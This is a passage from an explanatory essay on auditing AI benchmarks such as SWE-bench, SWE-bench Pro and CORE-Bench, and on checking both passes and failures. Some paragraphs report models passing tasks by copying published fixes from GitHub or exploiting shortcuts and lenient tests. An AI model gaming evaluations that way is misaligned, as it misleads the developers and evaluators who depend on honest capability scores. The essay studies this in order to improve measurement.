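The audit was also one-sided. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, which made sense for explaining a slowdown, but the audit did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Some of those may have tests so weak that a wrong answer passes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the graders run only the test files that the original programmers changed, so they can miss damage elsewhere in the project.

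The research organization METR checked solutions that had passed instead. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four programmers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in such decisions. METR does not call this a fundamental limit on what the models can do, because the models, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. A reader who saw only one of the two audits would adjust the models' scores in only one direction, up after OpenAI's or down after METR's.

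### SWE-bench Pro

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks from the benchmark's 731 public ones. The most common problem was lenient tests. One task was to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied an address. Another test checked whether 3 is "not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, and counted only the wrong answer, "false", as correct.

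In July 2026, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its own audit of a coding test on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher who reviewed the agents' findings judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the test. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test.

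Some of the tests were too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two. Other tests let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

The leading model's score of 80.3% was also a sign that the benchmark was flawed. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done so through lax tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements, recall or copying. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

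Copying doesn't show that a model couldn't have solved the task. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of them. It would therefore have been wrong to dismiss all 351 passes or to accept them all, since the model could solve about two thirds of the tasks without copying from GitHub. That fraction is approximate, because a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and blocking GitHub doesn't stop a model from remembering a solution.

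Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. In one repaired task, the model had to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions led models to answer "Sample.app", and every setup failed. After the researchers added the missing requirement to the instructions, all five systems they describe passed. On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%. Some of that score may still come from memory, since the original fixes were public before developers trained the models, but most of the earlier failures were clearly weak evidence of what the best models could do.

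### Paired checks

These audits suggest questions to ask about any result, with a question about passes for each question about failures.

| What to check | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Is it fresh, and would a wrong answer fail? | Is it solvable as written, and would any right answer pass? |
| The conditions | Does the success survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Does the failure survive more time, output or computing? |
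| The attempt | How many tries did the model have? | Which model was it, with what settings and software? |
| People | Who helped, and how much? | How do people do under the same conditions? |

Researchers can quickly look for unsolvable tasks by giving the grader an answer already known to be correct. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that 23 of 50 SWE-bench tasks failed this check in the researchers' own setup, which differed from the official one. However, the check would not catch the `get_annotation` flaw, because the original fix contains a function with that name. To catch it, someone has to solve the task from the description alone. Dan and colleagues used this method on instructions their engineers had corrected. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, wrote a new solution, and the correction stayed only if that solution passed.

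Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested whether models still succeed on SWE-bench Verified when its tasks are altered. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, and rearranged and rewrote code without changing what it did. Four models' scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, but on 110 tasks newer than the model, its score stayed at 17.3% after the same changes. Chen and colleagues infer that the changes don't make tasks harder and that the models had been relying on familiar names and layouts. The comparison is suggestive, but 17.3% is only 19 tasks, and a proportional drop would have been four or five tasks, which is small enough that chance could have masked it. Relying on familiar names and layouts also doesn't mean that a model memorized the answers, since human programmers work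 faster in projects they know.

Giving an AI agent more time can show whether the time limit caused its failure. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, classified 56 failures on CORE-Bench, a test in which AI agents rerun the code behind scientific papers and report the results. Seventeen were timeouts. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had computed the right answer but reached the 45-minute limit before submitting it. In 14 of the 17, however, the agent had been making one unsuccessful repair after another, and extra time might not have helped.

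Asking how many tries were made guards against relying on a lucky best attempt, and asking which model was used guards against relying on the out-of-date failures that Bowman criticized.

Human help can be hard to see in an announcement. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an AI agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but it made two errors along the way, and a person had to fix one of them. The researchers recommend that evaluators state how much help they allow and publish a record of what the agent did.

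Comparisons between AI and people need similar care. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, adds that people, like AI models, can perform below their ability if they lack time, tools or a reason to try hard. The time limit alone can determine whether the AI or the people do better. In *PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 and people with graduate training in machine learning tried to replicate research papers. o1 was ahead at first, but the people overtook it after 24 hours.

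### One pass and one failure

GPT-5.2's pass on the `edit_only` task does badly on these checks. The task was not fresh, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the model made or whether anyone tried an altered version. Renaming the parameter in both the description and the tests would be a useful alteration, because a pass would then be evidence that GPT-5.2 can write the feature. The original pass is mainly evidence that it had read about Django. A failure would not have been good evidence against its programming ability either, because the description left out something the tests required.

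Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which looked like a serious weakness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team that ran the test, reports that the same model scored 78% when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran it with a different harness, the company's programming tool Claude Code. The team then found that it had marked eight correct answers wrong, some because of tiny rounding differences. A ninth task was impossible because the data it needed was no longer online. Correcting these errors raised the score to 95%. Two failures remained, one because the agent could not get the required software packages to work together.

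The harness made the largest difference, but Claude Code was not better for every model. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with it than with the team's standard harness. The 42% therefore described how one model did with one harness, which is a poor guide to the model itself. The test's creators had done every task by hand three times, so people could do the tasks when the test was built, but this doesn't show how people would do under the agents' time limit.

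This first review looked only at failures, so it could only raise the score. Nadgir and colleagues later examined passes too and found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as a file that already contained the answer. They corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones, bringing the total to 39. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 89.7% on this version. With so few tasks, chance could explain the drop from 95%, but both scores are far above 42%. Scores were also high on 19 tasks drawn mostly from other fields, all of which GPT-5.4 solved on its highest setting.

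### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Checks made after a result are open to abuse, because people look harder for faults in results they dislike. One protection is for a critic and a supporter to each write down, before a test, how likely they think various scores are. These predictions give the likelihood ratios in advance, so neither person can later decide that they had expected the result all along.

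They could also design the test together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, particularly at the start, but thought the research was better. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. No one said the results favoured the other side more. The participants advised recording predictions, signing an agreement before starting and bringing in a neutral arbiter.

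These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project. The method may still suit disputes about AI better than many disputes in psychology, since researchers can easily rerun a model and change one condition at a time. For example, the two sides could commission new programming tasks, have an outsider confirm that each is solvable from its description, and fix the harness, the time limit and the number of tries. If the critic predicted a score below 30% and the supporter predicted one above 70%, the critic would find it hard to explain away a score of 75%.

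### What the checks cost

For SWE-bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 suspicious tasks, or about two hours per task. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 individual reviews. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on the iPhone app alone. Most of that went to monitoring the app's status, and they think $25 would have covered building and submitting it. AI agents can do some of the checking, but on SWE-bench Pro they found fewer broken tasks than the engineers.

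Repairing a test also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. An evaluator who corrects the grading has to rerun older models, because otherwise part of any improvement may come from the repair. Fresh questions have a drawback too, since developers can train on them once they are published.

Sampling would reduce the work of checking without favouring passes or failures. For the model that passes 400 of 500 tasks, an auditor could review 50 random passes and 50 random failures. If 5 of the passes and 25 of the failures were on flawed tasks, the estimate for the whole test would be 40 flawed passes and 50 flawed failures. Excluding those would give a corrected score of 360 out of 410, or about 88%, after 100 reviews instead of 500.
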